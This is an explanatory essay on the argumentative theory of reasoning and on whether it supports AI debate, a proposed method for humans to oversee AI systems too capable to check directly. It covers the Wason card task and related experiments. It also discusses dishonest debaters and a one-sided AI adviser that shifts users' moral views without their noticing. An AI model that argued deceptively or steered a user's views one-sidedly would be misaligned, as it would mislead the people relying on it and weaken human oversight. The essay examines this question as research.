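# The argumentative theory of reasoning, and whether it supports AI debate on moral questions

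## The question and the concepts it needs

In the argumentative theory of reasoning, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that the main evolved function of human reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate the arguments other people offer. A more familiar view is that reasoning is a tool for correcting one's own mistakes when thinking alone. Mercier and Sperber's best-known evidence comes from logic problems that look easy but that most people get wrong when they work alone. Many of the same people get them right after discussing them with others.

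Researchers in AI safety have meanwhile proposed a procedure that resembles such a discussion. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. If argument helps people reach right answers, listening to AI systems argue might help them too, perhaps even on moral questions. But psychologists can tell that discussion improves performance on a logic problem because they can check the answers. Moral questions have no agreed answers to check against, so it is unclear whether discussion improves people's answers to them, or even what would count as improvement. The theory and the experiments might support AI debate as an aid to moral reflection (trying to improve one's moral views by testing them against reasons, facts, cases and objections). They might instead support it only for tasks whose answers someone can check, or not at all.

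### Four cards

The logic problem at the centre of this literature is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule to test is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

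The usual answers are "E and 4" or just "E". The right answer is E and 7.

A card breaks the rule only if it has a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other. The E needs to be turned over because it might have an odd number on its back. The K can't break the rule because it has a consonant. The 4 can't break it either, though people are tempted to turn it over. A vowel on its back would fit the rule, and so would a consonant, because the rule doesn't say that only vowels can have even numbers on the back. Most people leave the 7 alone, but it needs to be turned over because it might have a vowel on its back. In general, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so the cards to turn over are the one that shows P and the one that shows not-Q.

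The difficulty depends a good deal on the wording. Most people fail the abstract version, but when the same logic is presented as a social rule that someone has to enforce, such as "anyone drinking beer must be over eighteen", most see straight away that they should check the beer drinker's age and what the sixteen-year-old is drinking.

Groups also do far better than individuals on the abstract version, and the structure of the problem suggests why. Someone who understands why the 7 must be turned over can explain it in one sentence, by asking the listener to suppose there is an A on the back. The listener can then check the reasoning himself, without having to trust the speaker or defer to her expertise.

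### Demonstrable, judgmental and checkable

Psychologists who study groups call a problem of this sort demonstrable, meaning that someone who understands the right answer can show others that it is right, using knowledge they all share. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) gives another example. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is, she is a married person looking at John, and if she is not, Paul is a married person looking at her. Anyone who can follow the two cases has to accept this, even if they first thought the puzzle gave too little information to tell.

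The demonstration works only because everyone present accepts the same rules of inference. Laughlin, in *Group Problem Solving*, accordingly describes solutions as demonstrably correct within a mathematical, logical, scientific or verbal system. Whether a solution can be demonstrated depends on both the problem and the group. A proof in advanced algebra demonstrates nothing to people who don't know its terms. A later section sets out what a group needs before a demonstration can succeed. Problems with correct answers also differ from one another. *The Task Space*, a framework for research on teams, gives the example of a crossword and an algebraic equation. Researchers class both as "intellective", meaning that they have a correct answer, but the crossword requires vocabulary and the equation requires mathematics. Such differences could affect how well a group does.

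A judgmental problem has no answer that the group could show to be right. Matters of value and taste are judgmental, and so are uncertain estimates. Mercier and Claidière put two moral problems of this kind to visitors at a science fair held in eleven French towns in 2017. They asked how much money someone should receive for losing a little finger in an accident at work, and how much for discovering earthworms in a restaurant meal she had been eating.

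A group may be unable to show that an answer is right even when someone else can check it. For a third question at the same fair, Mercier and Claidière asked other visitors how many goals the teams scored in the 2010 football World Cup. The answer is 145, and anyone with the records can confirm it. The visitors did not have the records, and the organisers had told them not to look the answer up on their phones. A visitor who remembered the figure could have told her neighbours, but she could not have shown them that it was right. They could still have reasoned that the tournament had 64 matches and football matches tend to produce two or three goals, so the total was probably between 128 and 192. That is a decent argument and it narrows the range, but it doesn't come near to proving that the answer is 145.

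The World Cup question is therefore checkable, because there is an independent standard for judging an answer right or wrong. It was not demonstrable for the people in that room, but it would have become so within seconds if they had been given their phones back.

The researcher needs checkability to say that discussion improved answers and did not merely change them. Demonstrability matters to the participants because it determines whether the person who is right can offer anything stronger than a plausible case. An experimenter can hold the answer key while the participants have only plausible arguments to go on. If discussion helps them anyway, the easy explanation from the four cards, that one person saw the answer and showed it to the rest, will not account for the improvement.

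The question about the little finger is neither demonstrable nor checkable, so Mercier and Claidière had no correct answer to score responses against. Instead, they recorded whether each response matched the option that had been most common before discussion. This kind of measure can show that people changed their minds, but not whether they changed them for the better. Mercier and Claidière had expected no systematic shift and included the moral questions only as a control. On their reviewers' advice, they moved the results to a supplement, with a warning that no strong conclusion could be drawn from them.

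Mercier and Claidière write that their ethical problems "had no correct answer". That may be true of a sum of money for a finger, but the lack of an agreed answer does not show that moral questions in general have no correct one. A philosopher who believes in moral truths can accept everything above and add only that nobody has a set of correct answers that all sides would recognise. Moral questions are also not purely judgmental. Someone who proposes a small sum for the finger because she thinks the loss hardly weakens a person's grip is relying on a factual claim that a hand surgeon could correct. Someone who proposed more for the worms than for the finger might want to revise one of the figures after seeing them side by side. People can sometimes demonstrate facts and inconsistencies to one another, and how much of a moral disagreement consists of these varies from case to case.

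### AI debate as first proposed

Developers often train AI systems by having people judge the systems' output, which works only as long as people can tell good output from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to keep supervising systems whose work is too difficult for a person to assess directly.

In their game, two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can. The two can be copies of the same model, so that neither is more capable than the other.

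In this design, the systems choose which answers to defend and may give the same one, so the rules don't force either of them to defend a falsehood. (Experimenters often assign one side the wrong answer to see whether that side loses, as Irving and colleagues did in their small test with images.) The debate is used for training, and afterward the system can state its answer without a debate. A person who used AI debate to think through a moral question would be using it for a different purpose, because she would read the arguments herself and the point would be their effect on her views.

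The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, the best way for a system to win should be to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent will expose anything false.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. A judge who hears only this can't tell whether somewhere else would be better. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so he takes the lead. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge might have been confident but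 wrong before hearing about the passport problem, and again before hearing how to solve it. The debaters never list every consideration about beaches and February weather. They follow a single line through the tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that if both debaters are strong, the line they choose is evidence about the whole tree.

Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take. Suppose the judge is a procedure $H$ that can carry out only quick checks, so that alone it can answer only easy questions. If one system supplies a piece of evidence $x$, the judge can also handle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which ask whether some $x$ makes $H$ accept the claim $q$. Solutions to these problems may be hard to find but are quick to check. If an opponent then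 replies with $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, which asks whether there is an opening statement that the judge will accept whatever the opponent says back. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfectly played debate covers the class known as PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

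Suppose, for example, that the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, which is more than the judge can count. Alice states the total and how many fall in the lower half of the range, which fixes how many she is claiming for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and so on until the dispute has shrunk to one number. The judge settles the game by testing whether that number is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

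Alice needs a great deal of computing power for this, because the work of finding the true count grows exponentially with the length of the number. The original theory assumed that the honest side could do this much computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of the game in which the honest side can win with far less computation, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially more. Work on the proposal continues, for example in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

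The prime example works because each step narrows the disagreement without resolving it, until the debaters reach a step the judge can settle. They reduce a problem that nobody could demonstrate to the judge all at once to one that anybody could. A dispute over compensation for a lost finger might shrink in the same way to a fact about grip strength, or it might equally shrink to a clash between two values, with nothing left for the judge to test. Irving and colleagues allow for the second outcome. In their account, a debater may argue that a question is too hard to answer with confidence, for instance because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and judges should reward this admission when the debater can justify it.

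### Why moral questions invite a second voice

According to Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, the theory he shares with Sperber implies that people who reason alone mostly find arguments for what they already believe, which is called myside bias. Irving and colleagues likewise remark that ordinary human thought is often not adversarial enough. This makes AI help with moral reflection attractive, because an AI system can produce an objection, an awkward case or a missing fact at any hour, and its user need not lose face before a friend. But it can also argue for one side only, and the user may never notice what it left out, just as the traveller who heard only "Alaska" could not know about Bali. The influence could be considerable, since conversations with a chatbot had large and persistent effects on people's attitudes in recent studies that Mercier cites. A user misled on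 a moral question may also never come across facts that correct her, as she might on a factual question, and she can come to hold the adviser's view as her own. Researchers who test AI debate usually compare it with consultancy, a formal version of this situation in which one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it.

A second system with a reason to object is an obvious remedy for one-sidedness, but Irving and colleagues were unsure it would be enough. They grant that someone could easily trust debate to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog and still be sceptical of it on complex moral questions. They worry about the judge, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other may have no reply that changes the judge's mind. They also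 ask whether argument can talk people out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They left these questions to future experiments and sketched one, which would take a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and test whether the bias lessens as the debate grows from one step to two or three.

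## The argumentative theory as Mercier and Sperber present it

Irving and colleagues worried that a human judge would rate an argument by whether she already believed its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber expect people to be strongly biased when they come up with arguments, but much less so when they judge other people's. They derive this difference from a claim about why humans came to reason. Their long article *Why do humans reason?* (2011) gives the fullest statement of that claim and reinterprets several decades of experiments by other psychologists.

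### Why anyone would listen to an argument

Mercier and Sperber start with communication in general, among animals as well as people. Communication lasts only if it benefits both senders and receivers, because a side that gained nothing would evolve to stop taking part. But senders can often gain by misleading receivers, and if this happens too often, receivers no longer benefit from listening.

Some signals are reliable because they are hard to fake. *Natural born arguers*, a later account of the theory for education researchers, gives the example of gazelles that leap about in front of a predator instead of fleeing. Only a fit gazelle can keep this up vigorously, so the predator can tell that a chase would be pointless, and both animals save their strength. Human speech rarely proves itself true in this way. Saying "I am not mute" does, as Mercier and Sperber point out, but most false statements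 are as easy to say as true ones.

Listeners therefore need some protection, which Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance. People trust some speakers more than others according to their competence and goodwill, and even three-year-olds take competence into account. They also compare what the speaker says with what they already believe. These checks tend to reject too much. If a message contradicts the listener's beliefs and comes from someone she has no special reason to trust, she will probably dismiss it, even though it may be true and useful. The speaker loses too, because he couldn't get his message across.

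Suppose a man tells a companion not to drink from a stream she has used for years. She might take a doctor's word for it, but the man has no such authority. He can remind her that she would never drink from a pool with a dead animal in it, then show her the dead goat lying in the stream round the bend. She doesn't have to rely on his word, because he has started from things she believes or can see for herself and shown her that rejecting his conclusion would now be less coherent than accepting it.

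He has used reasoning to find premises that would persuade her, and she has used it to check whether those premises support what he says. Both have gained by it. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier (2011) asks readers to imagine two ancestors who lack this ability. They are stuck as soon as they disagree, and they can't cooperate on a plan unless they agree on it.

In Mercier and Sperber's theory, reasoning has to benefit listeners as well as speakers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who admires the theory, left out the listener when he summed it up by saying that evolution designed reasoning "to help us win arguments". Mercier and Sperber told Boyd (2018), in the interview *Evolution and the Enigma of Reason*, that a mechanism that served mostly to manipulate people could not have lasted, because listeners would have evolved to ignore reasons. They added that people who could always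 trust one another's word would have no use for reasons. So the theory applies to people who have enough in common to make listening worthwhile, but not enough to believe whatever they hear.

### What "main function" means

When Mercier and Sperber say that reasoning is "for" argument, they mean that argument is a function of reasoning in the biological sense, an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions, and what it suits best can sometimes show which is the main one. In their example, people both walk and run on their feet, but a foot that rests its whole sole on the ground suits walking better than running, which is strong evidence that walking is its main function. They accept that reasoning can also help someone correct a mistake or plan for something new, and that such benefits may have contributed to its evolution, but they claim that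 it suits argument best.

Nobody can dig up a prehistoric argument, and Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that archaeology can hardly settle the matter. They can cite anthropologists who have watched people argue in small-scale societies, but they rely mainly on whether the features of reasoning fit the proposed function. *Natural born arguers* compares this to working out what a saw is for without knowing who made it. A saw cuts well and drives nails badly. It has sharp teeth, which help with cutting, and no flat, heavy end, which would help with nails. If reasoning turned out to have the features one would want in a tool for solitary thought, the theory would be wrong. (Other researchers draw different conclusions from the same features, as the next section explains.)

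A trait can also do what it evolved to do without being admirable. *Natural born arguers* warns that even if myside bias helped our ancestors in conversation, it does not follow that teachers should encourage it. The claim about reasoning's function does not imply that the conclusions people reach by arguing are good, either.

### Intuitions about reasons

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" more narrowly than most people do, so their theory leaves out much of ordinary thinking. In Mercier's examples, a pedestrian who sees a car coming fast and stays on the kerb without considering any reasons for doing so isn't reasoning, and neither is a shopper who takes her usual cereal from the shelf. The shopper is reasoning if she has never bought chocolate spread and compares the prices and calories of several brands, because she is considering these facts as reasons for choosing one over another.

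Mercier and Sperber think reasoning itself depends on intuitions about whether one thing is a good reason to believe another. For example, Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" strikes most people as a good argument straight away, though philosophers still disagree about what makes it good. Many psychologists, by contrast, distinguish quick, effortless intuition from slow, deliberate thought, and count reasoning as deliberate.

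*Natural born arguers* illustrates the point with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, most people say ten cents. The answer is five, because the bat then costs $1.05 and the two make $1.10. Many people who hear this explanation see at once that it is right, with no feeling of effort, even though they had failed to come up with it themselves. A longer argument is a chain of such steps, and the conscious work is finding them and putting them in order. In *Replies to Critics* (2019), Mercier and Sperber likewise write that to understand a mathematical proof, a student must already be able to grasp each step.

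Arguments may also draw on intuitions about their subject matter. Mercier (2012), in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, gives the example "You shouldn't drink this milk because it smells bad." The argument works because the listener would already avoid milk that smelled bad. Mercier calls the general idea speculative. If it is right, a moral argument would work by getting someone to apply an intuition she already has to a case where she hadn't thought to apply it. Two people with different moral intuitions could then both reason well and still disagree.

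### What the theory predicts

Mercier and Sperber derive five main predictions. People should be good at evaluating other people's arguments. They should show myside bias when they produce their own. They should reason best in discussion, especially with people who disagree with them. When they reason alone about an opinion they hold, they should mostly rationalize it, as if preparing to defend it. And when they reason about a choice, they should tend towards the option that is easiest to justify, whether or not it is best.

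To support the claim about evaluation, they cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1979), who gave students arguments for introducing a comprehensive final exam. Some students heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should have to take the exam because graduate students did. Students who would have had to sit the exam were much more influenced by the strong arguments than the weak ones.

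A version of the four-card problem illustrates myside bias. Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked people to test a rule that applied a stereotype to all members of a group. Participants who belonged to the group and found the stereotype unflattering had a motive to prove the rule wrong, and more than half of them chose the right cards. In every other condition, fewer than 20 per cent did. People can evidently look for the card that would disprove a rule, but they tend to do so only when they want the rule to be false.

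The evidence on discussion also comes largely from the four-card selection task. About 10 per cent of people solve the standard version alone, but in one experiment about 80 per cent solved it in groups. A later section examines these results.

Koriat and colleagues (1980) studied people reasoning alone. They asked participants general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome, and had some of them list reasons supporting their answers. This did not change their confidence, presumably because they had been thinking of such reasons anyway. Participants who had to list reasons against their answers became much less overconfident.

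Valdesolo and DeSteno (2008) found something similar with a moral judgement. Their participants could take a short, pleasant task and leave a long, hard one for somebody else, or let a computer assign the tasks at random. Those who took the easy task rated their conduct as fairer than did the people left with the hard one. The difference disappeared when participants had to give their ratings while occupied with another mental task, which left them hardly able to reason. Mercier and Sperber conclude that participants had been using reasoning to find excuses.

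Simonson (1989) offered people a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one, priced so that the two were about equally popular. He then added a third beer, which cost more than the better one but was no higher in quality. More people now chose the better beer, because they could say that it was as good as the new one and cheaper. The effect was larger when people had to justify their choice. In an experiment by Hsee (1999), 68 per cent of participants chose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, though 54 per cent thought they would enjoy the heart more. Choosing the bigger, more valuable chocolate is easier to defend than rejecting it out of disgust at its shape.

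Researchers had published all these findings before 2011, so Mercier and Sperber were mostly explaining known results. They also concede that most of their predictions follow from other theories. Mercier doesn't consider the success of groups strong evidence against the traditional view that reasoning is a tool for improving one's own beliefs, because that view doesn't imply that groups should do badly. The failures of people reasoning alone are stronger evidence, since such a tool should work for someone thinking alone. This is why much of the evidence for the theory concerns poor reasoning. When the best option is also the easiest to justify, both views predict the same choice, so Mercier and Sperber concentrate on cases where people chose badly. But they think reasoning usually leads to good decisions, because good decisions tend to be easier to defend.

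### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

AI debate depends especially on people's ability to evaluate arguments, and a well-known experiment seems to show that they evaluate them badly. Lord and colleagues (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime, with almost identical methods but opposite conclusions. Both groups rated the study that contradicted their view as much worse than the other.

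Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants already had an opinion to defend, so they spent their time producing objections to the unwelcome study. On this account, the bias came from producing arguments, even though the task was to evaluate one. *Natural born arguers* builds on this by distinguishing a reader's initial evaluation of an argument, which should be fairly unbiased, from her final rating, which she gives after thinking of counterarguments. If the argument is conclusive, as in the bat-and-ball problem, she will find no good counterarguments, and her final rating should be close to her initial evaluation.

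This defence is reasonable but only partly reassuring about moral questions. Few moral arguments are conclusive, so a reader who dislikes the conclusion will usually find something to say against them. Her final rating also determines whether she changes her mind. *Natural born arguers* accepts that final ratings matter in practice, and treats the success of groups as the most persuasive evidence that the initial evaluation is fair. That evidence is indirect, and the most dramatic results come from problems with demonstrable answers.

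In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) made a more direct comparison by getting people to judge their own arguments without knowing it. They adapted a trick from Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), who had people rate their agreement with moral statements, secretly reversed some of the answers, and asked them to explain their views. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had said.

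In their first experiment, Trouche and colleagues gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems online. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and explained why. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer next to a different answer and an argument for it, supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds.

On one problem the reminder was false. Participants who had answered wrongly saw the right answer presented as their own, and those who had answered correctly saw the most common wrong answer. The answer and argument attributed to another participant were the participant's own from a few minutes earlier.

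In the second experiment, 174 people first gave quick, intuitive answers to all five problems. They then wrote their arguments and could change their answers as they did so. The rest of the procedure was the same as in the first experiment.

Afterwards, the researchers described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it. The main results cover only those who said no, except for a few who switched to a third answer.

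| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the trick | 53% | 46% |
| People in the main analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been wrong | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Rejected it when their answer had been right | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |
| Right answers before judging the argument | 41% | 43% |
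| Right answers after judging the argument | 62% | 64% |

More than half of these people rejected an argument they had thought good enough to give. They rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, though they had shown no such discernment when producing them. In the second experiment, 67 of the 86 kept their quick answer after writing a justification for it. Those who started with the right answer abandoned it about as often (24 per cent) as those who started with a wrong one (20 per cent). The share of right answers on this problem fell from 53 to 43 per cent, so the later improvement can't have come simply from seeing the problem again. Trouche and colleagues call this pattern selective laziness, meaning that people hold other people's arguments to a higher standard than their own.

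One reason for caution is that about half of the participants noticed the trick, or said they had, and these people had more often answered correctly. Discover's article about the study, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, also suggests that some of the others may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. That may well be true, but inattention alone would not explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

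A harder problem is that the false reminder also changed which answer people took to be theirs. Someone who had been wrong now saw the right answer presented as her own. She may have kept it because she recognised it as right, or out of loyalty to what she thought she had said, without finding any flaw in the argument against it. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations from better evaluation of the argument.

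Even if we take the figures at face value, the participants were fallible judges. When their own argument was presented as a stranger's, about a third of those who had given a bad argument accepted it, and more than 40 per cent of those who had given a good one rejected it. The arguments were also about logic problems, where most participants presumably had no stake in either answer.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that people evolved to offer weak arguments because doing so saves effort. A speaker who opens with a simple argument may find that it is enough. If it isn't, the listener will usually explain what is wrong with it, so the speaker doesn't have to guess every objection in advance. This works much less well for a person thinking alone, who may never hear the objection.

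A listener who can evaluate an argument for herself should depend less on who is offering it. Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment by Trouche, Shao and Mercier (2019), who attributed equally strong arguments to sources that participants either trusted or distrusted a great deal. The source did not seem to affect how good people thought the arguments were. But many arguments contain facts that the listener has to take on trust. Kahan and colleagues (2010) gave people statistics-heavy arguments about vaccination against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. Participants gave the arguments much more weight when the supposed source shared their politics. *Natural born arguers* explains that the participants were deciding whether to believe the statistics. A listener can't check an infection rate in her head the way she can check the arithmetic about the bat and ball. Moral arguments often include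 facts that she can't check this way.

### Biased advocates in a group

If people can judge one another's arguments reasonably well, myside bias may even help a group. Mercier and Sperber describe it as a division of cognitive labour. For example, three people working on Wason's four cards might disagree, with one favouring turning over E alone, another E and 4, and the third E and 7. Each person could weigh the case for and against all sixteen possible selections, including turning over nothing, but it is quicker for each to look for the best case for one selection and let the others attack it. People who favour an answer also often know the most about what supports it.

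Nobody in the group has to be right at the start. If every proposal is wrong and the members see why, they can propose and test new ones, so the group can do better than its best member would have done alone. An individual could in principle do the same by inventing several hypotheses and judging each in turn, but she would have to both argue for her ideas and judge them, and Mercier and Sperber think few people do this well.

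The arrangement fails if people judge as one-sidedly as they argue, because then nobody will be persuaded. It also depends on which views the group's members start with, because an answer that nobody favours may have no one to argue for it, however thoroughly the group examines the others.

### Justifying oneself

In 2011 Mercier and Sperber treated argument as the main function of reasoning. In their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) they added a second main function, justifying oneself to others. People want to know why their friends and colleagues act as they do, because this helps them decide whom to trust and what to expect. Philosophy Now's review, *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*, quotes them as saying that exchanging justifications is "first and foremost, a way to establish reputations and coordinate expectations".

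Someone who arrives late to meet a friend and explains that she stopped to help an injured cyclist is also telling the friend that she thinks this is a good reason for being late. She can then hardly complain when the friend is late for the same reason. In a passage of their book that Boyd put to them, Mercier and Sperber write that this commitment matters more to the audience than whether the speaker is right about what motivated her. Psychologists have found that people are often mistaken about why they did something, but on this view a justification can still serve its social purpose.

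If that is right, the reasons people give for a moral judgement would show what they are prepared to stand by, but may not reveal how they reached the judgement. Examining those reasons could still be worthwhile, because someone who finds that she can't accept the consequences of her stated reason has learned something about her commitments.

People also give reasons to show which side they are on. Mercier and Sperber agree, but they don't count this as part of what reasoning evolved for, since a bare statement of opinion or a political badge can show allegiance just as well.

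### When discussion should work

Mercier and Sperber expect discussion to improve people's views when they disagree, share an interest in finding the right answer, and can argue openly, but they do not expect every discussion to do so.

The disagreement has to be real. If everyone holds the same opinion, they give one another new reasons for it and have little motive to look for flaws. The likely result is group polarization, in which the group adopts a more extreme version of its original view. People who agree on an aim may still argue usefully about how to achieve it. Mercier and Sperber give the example of twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. All twelve thought slavery wrong, and they might have talked one another into demanding immediate emancipation, which had little chance at the time. Instead they settled on ending the British slave trade. Mercier and Sperber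 suggest that discussion helped because the twelve disagreed about the best means.

The common interest matters because people with a position to protect tend to treat an opponent's arguments as something to rebut. Mercier and Sperber told Boyd that presidential debates give a misleading picture of argument because the candidates are playing to the audience and not really trying to convince each other. They think most everyday arguments are between people who are cooperating on something and disagree about how to do it.

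In an open exchange, people feel free to state their views, criticise other people's and change their own. To encourage this, *Natural born arguers* recommends avoiding personal attacks, allowing plenty of time, and keeping groups to four or five people, because conversation breaks down in larger groups and smaller ones have less variety of opinion. On this account, group brainstorming often disappoints because the rules discourage criticism. Changing one's mind in public can also make one look unreliable, and Mercier notes that people strongly committed to a view may reject good information without reasoning about it at all to avoid this.

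Under these conditions, Mercier and Sperber expect good arguments to win even when a problem has no provable solution, though they add that this may not always be enough for the truth to win. They extend this hope to morality, and name the abolition of slavery as an achievement of intense public argument. But a good argument can have a false conclusion, as when a careful estimate of the number of goals scored in a World Cup gives 170 and the correct number is 145.

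## Rival accounts of what reasoning is for

Mercier and Sperber's 2011 article appeared with more than twenty commentaries and a reply to them. Many commentators agreed that reasoning and argument are closely connected but doubted that reasoning is mainly for arguing. Other philosophers have since offered alternatives.

### Thinking ahead

The psychologist Jonathan Evans defended the traditional view in his commentary, *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*. He accepted that reasoning may have begun as argument. But a trait that evolved for one purpose can take on another, which biologists call exaptation, and Evans thinks people came to use reasoning to work out the consequences of actions they had not yet taken. For example, politicians have not used nuclear weapons on their enemies since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the consequences. Older learning mechanisms,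 which humans share with other animals, repeat whatever worked before, so they are of little use for a new problem.

Evans draws on the work of Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who studies why some people reason better than others. People who do well on unfamiliar problems tend to score higher on general intelligence and working memory. Some of them, especially the more able, can also set aside their beliefs and reason from a supposition. One would expect this if reasoning were a general tool for individual thought.

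Mercier and Sperber reply that people may look ahead using imagination and simulation, and that it isn't clear which features of reasoning suit it to that task. What psychologists call deliberate thought may be several mechanisms, such as planning, imagination and reasoning, which all use working memory. That would explain why people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. Sperber also argues, in *The Function of Reason*, that scientific achievements are collective, though people cite them as proof of what individual reason can do. Many people explore many directions over generations, and the lucky few then use reason to defend what they found.

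This is partly a dispute about the word "reasoning". Someone who pictures a river in flood and decides not to cross it is imagining. If she thinks "it rained in the hills, so the river will be high by noon, so we should cross now", she is planning and also reasoning, even by Mercier and Sperber's narrow definition. They accept that people do this but deny that its benefits explain why reasoning evolved. They think the failings of reasoning are easier to explain if it evolved for argument, and add that much of what psychologists know about those failings comes from Evans's own experiments.

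### An inner conversation

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran, drawing on the work of the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, suggest that reasoning is conversation turned inward. Someone used to hearing other people ask "but what about the winter?" starts to ask herself the same question, and comes to use it to make up her own mind. Reasoning would then have the form of a dialogue without having persuasion as its purpose.

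They also think the success of groups is hard to explain if people reason to persuade. Discussion should then make people better at defending what they already thought, yet they often change their minds. They concede, however, that confirmation bias fits Mercier and Sperber's theory better than theirs, since someone who wants to know whether a hypothesis is true has no reason to look only for evidence that supports it.

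Mercier and Sperber answer that reasoning evolved partly to change people's minds by giving them good reasons. They take its dialogue form as a sign that it is mainly for arguing, since a tool for solitary thought would have no obvious need for that form. A computer scientist who wanted a program to reason by itself would be unlikely to make it argue with itself, and the reasoning programs Mercier and Sperber knew of typically did not.

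That argument is weak, because natural selection adapts existing features to new uses. Feathers seem to have kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, so a feature's origin can be a poor guide to what it does now. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran can also explain the dialogue form, because they think thought inherited it from conversation. Mercier and Sperber have a stronger argument from the bias.

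The philosopher Keith Frankish suggests that even the bias might be useful to a solitary thinker. People benefit from settled opinions and from sticking to their plans, so they may collect arguments to keep themselves from wavering later. Mercier and Sperber reply that if weak resolve had been a serious problem, natural selection would probably have strengthened resolve directly.

### Thinking and acting together

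Wald and Smith, in *Collectivized Intellectualism*, keep the traditional purpose but argue that reasoning evolved to serve it in groups. They compare it to wolves hunting in a pack. Each wolf takes part because it gets more food that way, and the pack can bring down prey that no wolf could catch alone. Similarly, each member of a discussion gains more accurate beliefs. The members divide up the search for arguments and catch one another's mistakes. Catching mistakes matters because a small slip early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a badly wrong conclusion, and the person who made it may not notice.

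Like Mercier and Sperber, Wald and Smith can explain why people reason poorly alone, since an ability that evolved for use in groups may work badly outside them. Mercier and Sperber hold that reasoning first helped people overcome a listener's distrust, whereas Wald and Smith hold that it first helped them find out more than anyone knew at the start. Wald and Smith argue that early humans would rarely have needed reasons to overcome distrust but would often have gained from thinking together. They offer this only as a prima facie case, and a stronger one would be hard to make because no record of prehistoric conversations exists.

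According to Stimmel's *Picking Sides* (2016), the philosopher Andy Norman thinks reasoning evolved to align people's mental states with the world and with one another, so that they could do things like hunt together. Agreement can be useful even when the shared belief is wrong. For example, hunters who all go to the second-best valley may catch more than hunters who each go to a different one.

In 2011, Mercier and Sperber had already considered the psychologist David Pietraszewski's related suggestion that people argue partly to settle conflicts of interest. They replied that their theory covers arguments about what to do, because the speaker still offers reasons and the listener still judges them. They later moved closer to Norman's view by adding justification as a second main function of reasoning, partly because it coordinates expectations.

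### Learned from other people

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes and the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes give culture a much larger role. Massolo and Traversi summarise their views in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025). Heyes holds that people are born with a "genetic starter kit" and build on it with "cognitive gadgets", ways of thinking learned from their culture. Dutilh Novaes holds that deductive reasoning grew out of practices of argument. Deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are, is only one part of what Mercier and Sperber mean by reasoning.

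If reasoning is largely learned, practice should improve it a good deal. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn and her colleagues had young adolescents debate serious issues with one another by computer over many months. At first the students set out their own views and paid little attention to their opponents'. Later they looked for weaknesses in their opponents' arguments. Working alone, they also wrote better essays on a new topic than similar students at the same school.

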